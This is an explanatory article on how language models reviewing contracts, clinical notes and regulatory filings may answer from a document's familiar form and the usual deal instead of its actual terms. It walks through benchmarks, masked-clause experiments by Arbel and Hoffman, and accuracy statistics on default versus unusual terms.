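# Form-matching without functional understanding when language models review contracts, clinical notes and regulatory filings

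## What specialist documents say and what they do

Document review means reading specialist texts, such as contracts, clinical notes and company filings, to extract facts, flag errors or check the text against a standard. Lawyers review documents before one company buys another, hospital coders turn patients' notes into diagnosis codes, and financial regulators review the accounts that listed companies file. All of them now give part of this work to large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce wording. Specialist documents follow templates, so a model can often answer a question about one by recognising the type of document or clause and giving the answer that is usually right for that type. Form-matching means answering in this way, from a document's type, wording and layout instead of from what the particular text does.

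Contract review usually starts with extraction. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a technology company that wants to buy a video-game company. Before the deal closes, its lawyers search the seller's contracts for liabilities, and junior assistants pull out every clause that bears on a given risk. The benchmark has 4,128 questions of this kind about 102 real contracts, and the right answer to roughly 70% of them is that the contract has no such clause. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) describes most contract analysis as finding whether certain language is present, whether it applies and how far it reaches. It also includes searching signed agreements for anomalies, such as a non-standard limit on liability. Reviewers also check contracts against a standard. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) explains that lawyers often start from a template and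 then negotiate changes, which a reviewer has to find because they can matter legally and commercially.

Models already do much of this well. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) recounts an earlier comparison by the same authors in which models matched or exceeded the accuracy of junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers. High accuracy doesn't show how the models reached their answers.

### Form and function

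The form of a passage is its wording, position and layout. Its function is what it does, such as creating a duty or exception, recording a diagnosis, giving an instruction or reporting an amount. Some review questions can be answered largely from the form. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 legal tasks, and in 38 of them the model only has to decide whether a clause is of a certain type, for instance one that gives a party the right to audit the other's records. The sample clause for that type never uses the word "audit", so even this takes more than a keyword search. Another task is to decide whether an insurance policy covers a particular claim, and knowing that the document is an insurance policy helps little with that.

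The two come apart in the following examples, all of them invented.

A services contract reads: "Supplier's total liability shall not exceed the fees paid in the preceding twelve months, except for liability arising from the supply of the Services." This looks like a standard limitation-of-liability clause, which Corbo describes as capping the damages one party can claim from the other. But supplying the services is nearly all the supplier does under the contract, so the exception covers almost every claim the customer could bring, and the cap protects the supplier from very little. The cap would work if the exception were for "liability arising from fraud" instead. A reader who recognises the type of clause and reports "liability capped at twelve months' fees" would be right about that version, but is badly wrong about the actual contract.

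In a clinical note, "rule out pneumonia" means that a doctor suspects pneumonia and wants it investigated, while "pneumonia ruled out" means that the investigation has excluded it. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) labels radiology reports and groups "R/O pneumonia", the usual abbreviation of the first phrase, with findings that may be present, separate from negated findings. How a suspected diagnosis is coded also depends on the setting. Under the CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), the US rules for recording diagnoses as codes, if pneumonia is "still to be ruled out" when an inpatient leaves hospital, the coder records it as if the patient had it. For an outpatient visit, the coder must not code a "rule out" diagnosis and instead records the symptom, such as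 a cough, or the abnormal test result.

An annual report has a table headed "in thousands of dollars" that lists revenue as 4,250, which means $4.25 million. A reader who expects large companies to report in millions finds the right line and copies the right digits but takes the revenue to be $4.25 billion.

Real filings contain errors of this kind, though the ones on record were made by the companies that prepared the filings, not by language models. US companies attach machine-readable tags to their figures, and the tagged value sometimes disagrees with the printed one. The SEC's *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019), a notice from the US securities regulator, describes a company whose public float (the market value of the shares in outside hands) was $800 million in the readable filing and $8 billion in the tagged data. A later staff reminder, reprinted by the reporting-standards body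 XBRL US (2025), describes a float of $78 million tagged as $78. An automatic check, XBRL US's *Scaling Error in EntityPublicFloat* (2025), now tests for implausibly large or small values. It relies on a template expectation, which is what a reader would predict about a document from its type alone. The check should catch the $78 error, but a test of plausibility alone might well miss the $8 billion one, because a float of that size is unremarkable for a listed company.

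### Comprehension as behaviour

Nobody can directly observe whether a reader, human or machine, understands what a clause does, so a workable definition of comprehension relies on behaviour. A model comprehends a passage, for a given question, if its answer changes correctly when an edit changes the passage's function, even if the wording barely changes, and stays the same when an edit changes only the wording.

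For the liability clause, this means replacing "the supply of the Services" with "fraud" and checking whether the model's verdict on the cap changes. It also means rewriting the clause in plain English, with the same exception, and checking whether the verdict stays the same. For the annual report, a tester would change "thousands" to "millions" in the table heading and, in a separate test, move the original heading to a footnote. The definition needs both halves. A model that calls every liability cap effective is stable under paraphrase but misses every cap that an exception defeats. A model that changes its answer after any edit would pass the first half without distinguishing edits that change the meaning from edits that don't.

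Researchers often run the first half with minimal pairs, which are pairs of documents that differ only in one small passage that changes the correct answer. Any such test also requires experts to agree on the correct answer, and sometimes they do not.

Another way to test a model is to ask it to explain its answer. Guha and colleagues graded explanations separately on whether they were free of error and whether they contained analysis. In their example, about the sale of a bicycle, an explanation that restates the facts and the rule and names the right body of law is correct. It contains analysis only if it also infers that the law on sales of goods applies because a bicycle is a "good". Even then, a model may have learned the usual explanation along with the usual answer, though this is less likely to help it when the document has been edited.

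The behavioural definition leaves open whether a model understands anything in the fuller sense that philosophers and cognitive scientists debate. In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) propose that the brain's language system alone achieves only shallow understanding, a knowledge of how people talk about things. On their account, deep understanding requires passing information to other brain systems, which build models of minds, objects and places. Part of their evidence is that the language areas respond about as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence. They consider early language models such as GPT-2 the clearest example of shallow language processing, and they acknowledge that researchers still disagree about how much meaning text statistics can capture. Passing every test on edited contracts would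 not settle that dispute, but a model that fails them has misread the contract however the dispute is resolved.

### Why form is usually good evidence

Form-matching can work on contracts because similar wording mostly has a similar effect. Kahan and Klausner (1996) explain why in *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*. They argue that a firm that adopts a widely used term avoids drafting mistakes, saves effort, inherits court rulings on what the words mean and gives investors something they already know. Each new user adds to the stock of rulings and familiarity, which makes the term more attractive to the next. A cautious lawyer may also prefer a standard term even where a tailored one would serve the client better, because clients judge a draft largely by how the contract turns out and a standard term is less likely to produce an unexpected result.

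This makes recognition a sound way to work out what a clause does. If courts have construed a wording many times, recognizing it largely identifies its effect. Experienced lawyers also read contracts this way. Kahan and Klausner thought most standard terms work reasonably well, but pointed to some that do not. They explained how a term can remain standard after business conditions have made it obsolete, or spread to firms that would be better off with a different one.

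Form is weaker evidence for the terms that parties fight over. In *Precedent Terms*, Buccola and Hoffman distinguish boilerplate, such as the clause that selects New York law, from economically important terms that vary from deal to deal and that lawyers negotiate by arguing over what earlier deals contained. Their interviews with participants in the leveraged loan market suggest that these negotiated terms account for a large fraction of the variation between loans. A reader can estimate from past deals roughly where such a term will fall, but cannot learn from them which change one side won this time, which may be what a client most needs to know.

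Clinical notes repeat earlier text mainly because copying saves time, so the repeated text may no longer be accurate. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) found that 50.1% of the words in 104 million notes duplicated earlier documentation. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) used software logs from one intensive-care unit to trace where each character of a note came from. In notes by residents, who are doctors in training, 50% of the text was copied, 34% came from templates and 16% was typed or dictated. One reviewer then compared the copied text in 173 of these notes with the rest of the patient's record and found at least one error in 86% of them. Most of the 521 errors were omissions, but 58 were outdated statements. One note recorded that a patient's oxygen measurement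 had improved and that a heart drug was being stopped, but the measurement had since fallen and the drug had been restarted.

The 86% comes from one reviewer at one hospital, so it may not hold elsewhere. These faults are also in the notes themselves, so someone who read a note perfectly but had no other source would repeat them. They matter for form-matching because they make familiar wording a less reliable sign of what a sentence does. For example, a sentence where today's assessment belongs may describe an earlier day. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, a test of 46 models, also attributes redundant text that makes notes harder to search to templates and copying.

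If form is usually a good guide, a model that relies on it should do well on average and badly on unusual documents. Two results fit this expectation. Liu and colleagues tested 19 models from around mid-2025 and found markedly lower correctness on the less common and the longer types of clause. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) presents a small model specialised for Japanese law. When asked to list the risks a clause posed to a client, the model recovered 24% of the points on checklists that the researchers derived from official commentary, and it did worst on clauses slanted against the client.

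Neither result establishes form-matching as the cause. Models have fewer examples of rare clauses to learn from, and long clauses are harder to quote in full, as Liu and colleagues required for credit. Spotting a one-sided clause takes commercial judgement as well as careful reading. To separate these explanations, researchers have to edit the documents and check whether the models' answers change.

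### Counting the errors

A model can miss many unusual documents and still have a high overall score because such documents are rare. Suppose a lawyer reviews 200 hypothetical contracts, each with a liability cap, and judges that an exception defeats the cap in 20 of them. A model then flags each contract where it concludes that an exception defeats the cap.

| | Exception defeats the cap | Cap works | Total |
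|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the contract | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Model does not flag it | 5 | 165 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The model is right about 180 contracts out of 200, an accuracy of 90%. A model that called every cap effective without reading further would also score 90%. The standard measures pull the two apart:

- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of defeated caps that the model flags: 15 of 20, or 75%. The model that never flags anything scores zero.
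- **Specificity** is the share of working caps that it leaves alone: 165 of 180, or about 92%.
- **Precision** is the share of its flags that are right: 15 of 30, or 50%. It is this low, despite the high specificity, because working caps outnumber defeated ones nine to one.
- **F1** combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.60. A low value of either drags it down, and the 165 correctly unflagged contracts do not enter into it.

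Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, such as two lawyers or a lawyer and a model, after allowing for the agreement expected by chance. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the chance agreement. Here pₒ is 0.90. The lawyer finds a defeated cap in 10% of contracts and the model in 15%, so by chance they would both find one in 1.5% of contracts and both find none in 76.5%, which makes pₑ 0.78. Kappa is then 0.12 ÷ 0.22, or about 0.55. Kappa is zero for the model that never flags anything.

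All of these figures depend on what the researchers counted. In the radiology study, two doctors who independently labelled 1,000 reports reached a kappa of 0.957, and GPT-5.3 Chat, given ten worked examples, reached an F1 of 0.974 at spotting alert words that the report had negated. That is a strong result, but of the 1,160 negated or speculative keywords in Weng and colleagues' test, 982 were ordinary negations such as "no evidence of" and only nine were speculative, so the score is little evidence of how the model handles phrases like "rule out". On contracts, the best F1 that Liu and colleagues recorded was 0.644, for GPT 4.1 mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly answered that there was no relevant clause in only 1.1% of cases, but it scored only 0.497 because most of its errors were quoting a clause where the lawyers had marked none or quoting only part of the right one.

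## How much of a contract answer comes from the usual deal

Some sentence patterns are far more common in one subject than in others. Contracts, for example, are full of sentences built like "Supplier shall not be liable for indirect losses", which are rare in recipes and match reports. A language model trained on all these texts can learn the pattern along with the vocabulary, and the pattern may then steer it towards the usual answers for that subject.

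### Sentence patterns as a cue

A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in a body of text. "Where is Paris located?" and "Where is Oslo situated?" both follow the sequence adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. In an article from MIT, the researcher Chantal Shaib gives news writing as an example. A model trained on news learns how journalists put sentences together as well as what the sentences mean.

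*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) calls a template spuriously predictive of a subject if it is significantly more frequent within that subject than in the training data as a whole, that is, if P(template | subject) is well above P(template). Suppose a template accounts for 5% of the sentences in contracts but 0.1% of all sentences. A reader who sees it has good reason to think the text is a contract. The problem starts when a model goes straight from the template to a particular answer, regardless of the words in the sentence.

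The researchers built their own training set to control which patterns a model had seen with which subject. They took pairs such as Paris and France from a database derived from Wikipedia and sorted them into 17 relations, including country, occupation and genre. Each relation had its own, deliberately vague sentence pattern. Country pairs, for instance, appeared in sentences like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The researchers then trained six versions of OLMo-2, an openly available model, on 21,606 of these examples. The versions had 1, 7 or 13 billion parameters, each with and without earlier training to follow instructions.

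In the test, the models had to complete each pair in several versions of the surrounding sentence. One version kept the training wording, and three others replaced words with synonyms, antonyms, or random words of the same parts of speech. Another kept the meaning but changed the grammar. The last version put the pair into a pattern that the models had learned for a different relation.

With the training wording, the six models completed 91–94% of the pairs correctly. When the sentence followed another relation's pattern, they completed 35–51% correctly, an average fall of 51 percentage points. One model had correctly completed Catalonia with "Spain", but answered "province" when the sentence followed the pattern for saying what kind of thing something is. The fall was no smaller in larger models or in those with instruction training.

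Antonyms made almost no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same, with scores of 90–93%. Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning, but their materials support a weaker version of this claim. Some of the antonym sentences don't clearly reverse the meaning. For example, to "lack a superficial detachment" from France is close to being associated with it. The training sentences also never stated which relation they were about, so the pattern was the only clue to what the question was, and the models used it as they had been trained to. The pattern was not enough on its own, since accuracy was between 7% and 28% when random words filled it, as in "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under".

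The researchers then looked for the same effect in models they had not trained. They used tasks from FlanV2, a public training set that pairs each task with a fixed stock of prompts. One task was to label short messages as positive, negative or neutral. With synonyms in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 69% on familiar prompts and 36% on prompts from outside the familiar set. GPT-4o-mini fell from 100% to 44% and OLMo-2-7B from 85% to 48%, while Llama-4-Maverick stayed at 33%. In one example, the prompt asked which attitude a cheerful message did *not* have, and GPT-4o-mini answered positive.

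These drops are harder to interpret. A prompt counted as familiar if the model had answered its original wording correctly, and a model tends to do better on close rewordings of questions it already gets right, whatever the reason. Of the four models, only OLMo-2-7B was known to have trained on this data, and Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

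None of these tests used contracts, where the most useful cue is probably the type of deal rather than the grammar. Measuring how much a model relies on that cue requires real contracts and a way to remove the text that gives the answer.

### One hidden term

The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman ran an experiment of this kind in 2026. Hoffman explains in *Contract MadLibs* that they borrowed the method from machine learning, where part of a text is hidden, a reader predicts it, and the prediction is compared with the original. Critics of their earlier work had objected that legal meaning has no ground truth to test against, but in this experiment the parties' own words provide one.

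The study used three signed agreements from PACER, the paywalled database of US federal court filings, because models were unlikely to have trained on them. Each agreement had one term hidden and was paired with a dispute written so that the hidden term would settle it.

One agreement was between a talent agency and a touring rapper. In the dispute, the rapper slips, gets hurt and has to cancel a show, and the agency still wants its commission. The hidden clause entitles the agency to commission whatever the reason for the cancellation, unless the agency was grossly negligent. Another was a fee agreement between an injured worker and a law firm, which would take 33.3% of any money recovered before it filed a complaint and 40% of any recovered afterwards. A day after signing, the worker accepts $60,000 from the employer without consulting the firm. Under the hidden clause, the worker still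 owes the firm its full percentage.

The last, called Bottles, was a supply contract between a bottle manufacturer and a tea company. The tea company forecasts that it will need an extra truckload of 110,000 bottles, the manufacturer makes them, and the tea company refuses to take them. The hidden clause lets the manufacturer charge for stock that it holds because of a purchase order or a forecast.

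Readers saw the whole contract except the hidden term and chose one of four answers, so random guessing would score 25% on average. The human readers were 465 lay people recruited online, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice. The six models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1. Each model ran twenty times, and each run covered Bottles and one of the other two contracts.

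Lay readers chose the right answer 55% of the time, lawyers just under 60% and the six models 88%. The difference between lawyers and lay readers was not statistically significant. The models' scores ranged from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Opus 4.6.

The models did worst on Bottles, which they got right in 84 of 120 runs (70%), about the same as lay readers. The 88% average weights the three contracts equally, so the models must have averaged about 97% on the other two. Lay readers did worst on the agency contract, at 32%.

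Lawyers did unusually badly on Bottles, scoring 37.5% against 61.6% for lay readers, according to Hoffman. Most of those who got it wrong answered that the buyer owes money only for signed purchase orders, and their comments showed that they thought this was the industry norm. That arrangement is sensible, but these two companies had agreed to a different one. The lawyers' expectation of the usual deal led them to the wrong answer more often than ignorance of the industry would have.

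Anyone who answered correctly got a second question about the details of the hidden term. For Bottles, the question was what price the manufacturer could charge. The correct answer was either the current market price, $8,950, or the cost of raw materials plus storage, $6,400, at the manufacturer's choice. None of the 84 model runs that got this far answered correctly. In 81 of them the model chose the original contract price of $8,516, and in the other three it chose an option that let the manufacturer pick between the contract price and the market price. Across all three contracts, the models answered both questions correctly 54% of the time, against about 26% for human readers and 6.25% for guessing. Since the models scored zero on Bottles, they averaged about 81% on the other two contracts.

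Arbel and Hoffman think the prices listed at the start of the contract led the models to the wrong answer. They also take the failure as evidence that the models were not just reciting boilerplate, since models doing that would not fail so completely here and succeed so well elsewhere. That second inference is weak. Most people would expect a buyer to pay the contract price for goods made under a contract, so a model that answered from the usual deal would make exactly this mistake. Human readers did much better on the question, but they may not have read more carefully. Even people guessing at random would get a quarter of such questions right, which is better than a group that shares one wrong expectation and so gets none right.

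The clause that mattered was missing, so the 88% measures how well models can predict a clause from the rest of the contract and from what they know about similar deals, not how well they read clauses. Sometimes the rest of the contract nearly states the answer. For example, another section of the agency agreement states that a cancellation does not affect the agency's right to commission.

### The contract removed, then reversed

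To separate the two sources, Arbel and Hoffman removed the contract. They told the models it had been left out by mistake and gave them only its title, the dispute and the four possible answers. The models still scored 68%.

Without the contract text, scores on the fee agreement and Bottles rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. On the agency contract, accuracy dropped to barely above chance, although the leading models had scored over 90% with the text. The entire fall from 88% to 68% therefore came from the agency contract.

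Hoffman suggests that "maybe two-thirds" of this kind of gap filling is knowing what such deals look like. The scores give about the same figure. The models scored 63 points above chance with the contract (88 − 25) and 43 points above chance without it (68 − 25), which is 68% as much. But this figure averages two contracts where the text added nothing and one where it added nearly everything. A different choice of three contracts could easily have produced one-third or nine-tenths. The test without the contract also still included the description of the dispute and the answer options, either of which may have contained hints, so some of the 68% may not come from knowledge of the usual deal.

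Next, with a model's help, they rewrote each contract to favour the other side, so one that had been good for the buyer became good for the seller. The questions and answer options stayed the same, and the models' score fell to 60%.

The meaning of this fall depends on which answers counted as correct. If the researchers kept the original answer key, a model that followed the reversed contract would lose marks, so a lower score would show that the models were responding to the text. If they wrote a new key to match the reversed contracts, a lower score would show that the models often answered from the usual deal even when the contract differed from it.

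Hoffman's account suggests that the scoring used the original answer key. Hoffman writes that when the document changes, the models change their prediction "to one that's incorrect", and offers this as proof that they were using the document. A prediction that follows the new text can be incorrect only if the old answers still count. This fits less well with a passage in the researchers' discussion where they group this 60% with the models' score on unconventional clauses and treat both as estimates of accuracy on deals that depart from the usual terms. That makes sense only with a new key. The original key still seems more likely, because the argument that the models used the document depends on it.

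On that reading, reversing the contracts cut the share of answers that matched the original deal from 88% to 60%. The models therefore changed at least 28 answers in every 100 because of the text, but most of their answers still matched the original deal. Given only the title, the models matched the original deal 68% of the time. Adding the real contract raised that share by 20 points, while adding the reversed contract lowered it by only eight. Arbel and Hoffman call the models "excessively obstinate" when the contracts were reversed.

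The comparison is rough. It averages over three contracts, and any provisions the rewriting left unchanged would still have supported the original answers. Scoring against the old key also measures only how often a model departs from the old answer, not whether its new answer is right, as comprehension would require.

### The same test on more contracts

Three contracts are too few to generalise from, and a model may be good at multiple-choice questions about a contract without knowing much about the contract itself. Arbel and Hoffman therefore took 145 recently filed agreements from EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings. They hid one clause in each, described a dispute in neutral terms and asked three models a yes-or-no question about who should win. They asked it once from each party's side, in separate sessions, and the answers were consistent about 85% of the time.

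The models could often name the winner from the description of the dispute alone. In an initial set of 60 agreements, where chance was 50%, they were right 76% of the time without the contract and 82% with it, a gain of six percentage points.

The researchers then looked at hard disputes, defined for each model as those the other two models mostly got wrong without the contract. Adding the contract raised accuracy on these from 26% to 49%. Arbel and Hoffman take this as evidence that the models used the text, and the 23-point rise does suggest that. But 49% is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. The models scored well below chance without the contract because their expectations led them to the wrong side. Adding the text offset this overall, but they still could not tell who should win.

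The researchers chose this way of selecting hard disputes after collecting the data, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. They had also tried to identify hard disputes in advance by screening with two weaker models. With that approach, which succeeded once and failed once, they found no reliable gain from adding the contract.

The models also had to write the missing provision, which GPT-5.6 graded against criteria fixed in advance. It judged 53% of the provisions correct when the models had seen only the dispute, and 7.3 percentage points more when they had also seen the contract. By this measure too, most of what the models got right did not depend on the particular contract.

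A further test returned to four answer options and used the original six models on 119 commercial contracts, nearly all filed in 2025 or 2026. Each model answered once per contract, and 87.4% of the 714 answers were correct. Individual models scored between 84% and 92%.

Memorisation of these contracts can't explain the result. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both finished training in August 2025, and 112 of the 119 contracts were filed later. On those 112 they scored 91.1% and 88.4%, the same as their overall rates. A model outside the panel wrote the questions, which might have favoured related models, but leaving out the most closely related panel model changed the overall score only from 87.4% to 86.6%.

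Scores varied a lot with the type of contract. The models were right on 98% of promissory notes (written promises to repay a debt), 96% of securities and subscription agreements, and 95% of credit facilities, all of which follow market-standard forms. They scored 76% on employment agreements. Scores were lower on terms that parties negotiate more heavily: 67% on registration rights, which let investors require a company to register their shares for public sale, and 61% on indemnification provisions, in which one party agrees to cover the other's losses.

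The errors were also concentrated, with the 15 hardest contracts accounting for about three-quarters of them. All six models were right on 87 of the 119 contracts, and none was right on five. On two of those five, all six models chose the same wrong answer, and on the others they split five to one or four to two between two wrong answers. A model-assisted audit found that each of the five hidden clauses reversed a market or legal convention. One, in a licence agreement, let the licensee sublicense its rights to anyone without asking the licensor.

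Asking several models catches fewer errors when the models tend to make the same ones. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.54, where zero would mean the errors were unrelated. If all six models agree about a standard promissory note, the answer is very probably right, but their agreement on the sublicensing clause would have been misleading.

### Default and off-default terms

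Arbel and Hoffman had a model sort the 119 hidden clauses into default terms, which match the usual market practice or legal rule, and off-default terms, which depart from it. The six tested models were right 93.6% of the time on default terms and 59.8% on off-default terms.

These two rates and the overall score are enough to work out how common each group was. If *d* is the share of default terms, then

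93.6*d* + 59.8(1 − *d*) = 87.4

and so *d* = (87.4 − 59.8) ÷ (93.6 − 59.8) = 27.6 ÷ 33.8, or about 0.82. That is 97 of the 119 clauses, with 22 off-default. The split can be checked by counting answers. Six models gave 582 answers on 97 default clauses and 132 answers on 22 off-default ones. If 545 of the first group and 79 of the second were correct, the rates come to 93.6% and 59.8%, and the total of 624 correct answers out of 714 comes to 87.4%.

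By these counts, the models made 90 mistakes, 37 on default terms and 53 on off-default terms. The off-default clauses made up less than a fifth of the sample but accounted for almost three-fifths of the mistakes.

The overall score therefore depends heavily on how many unusual terms a sample contains. The table shows what the models would score on other mixes of usual and unusual terms if their accuracy on each kind stayed the same. The last column is for an imaginary reader who always chooses the usual term without reading the contract.

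| Share of default terms | Models | Reader who always picks the usual term |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 95% |
| 82% (the 119 contracts) | 87% | 82% |
| 70% | 83% | 70% |
| 50% | 77% | 50% |
| 25% | 68% | 25% |

On the actual sample, the models score only about six points higher than a reader who ignores the contract and assumes every term is the default. If more than about 90% of the terms were defaults, that reader would do better than the models. Using the text gives a large advantage only where unusual terms are common, and there the models' accuracy is much lower than the headline figure.

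The table assumes that accuracy on default terms and accuracy on unusual terms are each the same for every type of contract, which is probably too simple. If only the mix of terms differed, a score of 61% on indemnification provisions would mean that 96% of them were unusual, which is hard to believe. Promissory notes scored 98%, above the average for default terms, which no mix could produce at fixed rates. It seems more likely that both rates vary with the type of contract, and that unusual terms are harder to predict in heavily negotiated provisions than elsewhere. If so, a lawyer who mostly reviews indemnities should expect worse results than the table's fixed rates would predict.

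The models scored 59.8% on off-default clauses, so they were not simply reciting the usual term, which would have scored close to zero. Random guessing would have scored 25%. But the models were 34 points less accurate when the clause departed from the norm, so their expectations must have strongly influenced their answers. Arbel and Hoffman similarly conclude that models combine expectations about boilerplate with information from the particular contract.

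The average also combines two different situations. If the five clauses that every model missed are among the 22, they account for 30 of the 53 off-default errors, and the models were then right 79 times out of 102 (77%) on the remaining 17 clauses. So in most of the unusual contracts, the models had some cue that the hidden term was not the standard one, and in a few they had no cue or none they could use.

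The models may sometimes have got the answer from the description of the dispute rather than from the contract. In the 145-contract test, that description was often enough to identify the winner, and a dispute written around an odd clause may hint that the clause is odd. The reported figures for the 119 contracts don't include a run without the contract text, so we can't tell how much of the 59.8% came from such hints.

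A reader who can't see a clause, and finds nothing in the rest of the contract to suggest that it is unusual, should predict the usual term, even though that guess will sometimes be wrong. The experiment therefore measures the expectation that a model brings to a contract, which the actual wording has to overcome. The 40% error rate on off-default terms is not an estimate of how often a model would misread such a clause when reviewing the full contract. With the clause in view, these models would presumably do much better. Hoffman raises a related limit. Terms that parties write down may leave traces elsewhere in the document, which makes a deliberately hidden term easier to recover than one that the parties never wrote.

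A model sorted the terms into default and off-default, so the division is uncertain. Arbel and Hoffman call the result suggestive and note that even experts might disagree about which terms are standard. Random sorting errors would make the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is. But the sorting model's predictions probably resemble those of the tested models, so it may have been more likely to label a clause unusual when those models would not have predicted it, which would exaggerate the gap.

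There are only 22 off-default clauses, so relabeling a few would noticeably change the accuracy gap. If experts decided that two of the five clauses every model missed were standard, accuracy would rise from 59.8% to 66% on off-default terms and fall to 92% on default terms, shrinking the gap from 34 points to 26.

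## Exceptions, definitions and missing terms in contracts

In the masked-term experiments, the models could not see the clause that settled the dispute. A reviewer normally has the whole contract, but the clause that seems to settle a question may depend on a passage elsewhere. An exception may reverse it, a definition may narrow it, and a later clause may contradict it. Sometimes the contract has no clause on the point, and the reader has to work out what follows from that.

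### Exceptions

An invented confidentiality clause reads: "Recipient shall not disclose Confidential Information to any person, except to professional advisers who need it for the Project." To decide whether the recipient may send a confidential document to its accountant, a reader has to find the ban, notice the exception, and check whether the accountant is a professional adviser who needs the document for the project. If so, the clause allows the disclosure. A reader who recognises a standard non-disclosure clause and stops at "shall not disclose" would wrongly conclude that the disclosure is banned.

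Researchers identified this problem before today's large models existed. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) compared 607 non-disclosure agreements with 17 fixed statements, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination." A system had to decide whether each agreement entails the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it, and mark the passages that justify the answer. "Negation by exception" was one of the features that the paper said made the task hard. In the accountant example, the agreement entails that the recipient may share information with some outsiders, although the main clause prohibits sharing. The operative sentence was not always enough evidence, because an earlier paragraph could establish what the clause was about.

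Assigning each statement its most common label, without using the agreement's text, was right 67% of the time. Koreeda and Manning's system, built on the language model BERT, was right about 88% of the time. Its F1 was 0.83 for entailed statements but only 0.36 for contradicted ones, which they attributed to the small number of contradictions in the data. This explanation is hard to separate from form-matching, because a model trained on few contradictions will learn to predict them rarely. For about half of the statements, all the agreements that addressed the point received the same label, so a system only had to detect whether an agreement addressed it.

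*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) gives a recent example from the same collection, involving the statement that the recipient may acquire similar information from a third party. One agreement supports this only through an exclusion for information "lawfully obtained by the Receiving Party from a third party". Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model, answered "not mentioned" under one test condition and gave the correct answer under another. Nine of its 90 answers changed between the conditions, but it got 68 right in both because four corrections offset four new errors, so identical scores can hide different misreadings.

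### Exceptions to exceptions

An exception can have its own exception. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested this in *Confidently Wrong*, partly with an invented law on spacecraft crews. The law requires applicants to have 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital, but anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless of age or mission.

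Let *A* mean that the applicant has the hours and the licence, *B* that the applicant is 60 or over, *C* that the mission is orbital, and *D* that the applicant has 1,000 hours. The applicant meets the requirement if

*A* or (*B* and not *C*) or *D*

is true. A reader has to check all three routes, because failing one leaves the others open. The applicants in the table all qualify, but Claude Opus 4.6 rejected each of them in all three of its runs in March 2026.

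| Applicant | Hours and licence | Age exemption | 1,000-hour exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | No | No | Yes |
| Aged 22, 1,001 hours, no licence, orbital mission | No | No | Yes |
| Aged 60, 999 hours, licence, orbital mission | Yes | No, because the mission is orbital | No |

The 60-year-old meets the ordinary requirements, so the age exemption doesn't matter. A reader could go wrong by noticing the age, then the orbital mission, concluding that the applicant has lost the exemption, and stopping without checking the ordinary requirements. The model may have made this mistake, but the scores alone can't confirm it. GPT-5.4 got all three applicants right every time.

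Opus 4.6 judged 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases correctly. Simpson and colleagues ran the seven failed cases ten times each and got no correct answers in 70 attempts, so the errors were not random. When they prompted the model to evaluate each exemption independently, wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model wrongly accepted 20 applicants, including some with 499 flight hours. Its score fell from 90% to 65%.

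In April, Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 cases right under the same model name and prompt. GPT-5.4 also improved on a set of construction-insurance cases, from 56 out of 58 to 74 out of 74 on an enlarged set, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 correct to 60 on the spacecraft cases. Simpson and colleagues attribute these shifts to unannounced changes in the models. A change in their testing could also be the cause, although they report using the same test software in both months. They had earlier corrected a result for GPT-5.3 because their test software had cut off some of its answers, and they withdrew another result they could not reproduce. Whatever the cause, the March failures are poor evidence about the models people use now.

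Simpson and colleagues also have a commercial interest. Their company, Aethis, makes a rule engine that competes with asking a language model directly, and they present it as the remedy. The engine's perfect score on all 225 cases is uninformative because the benchmark uses the engine's own rules as its answer key. The author who wrote the insurance cases is not a lawyer, and no construction-insurance professional checked them.

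Newer models still made some mistakes on 20 harder insurance cases. In one, the policy excluded damage done in reaching a defective part but restored that cover for projects worth at least £100 million. The project was worth £200 million, but the claim had already failed an earlier condition. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at its default setting all granted cover. GPT-5.4 got it right when Simpson and colleagues set it to reason before answering. One would expect this mistake if the models matched the project's size to the £100 million rule without checking whether the claim reached that rule.

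The logic itself no longer seems to be the obstacle for the strongest models. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested models on artificial rules such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true", with negations nested up to eight deep. Some rules formed loops, where the answer depends on which of four logical conventions the reader applies. When the prompt named the convention, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly. Three smaller open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the convention.

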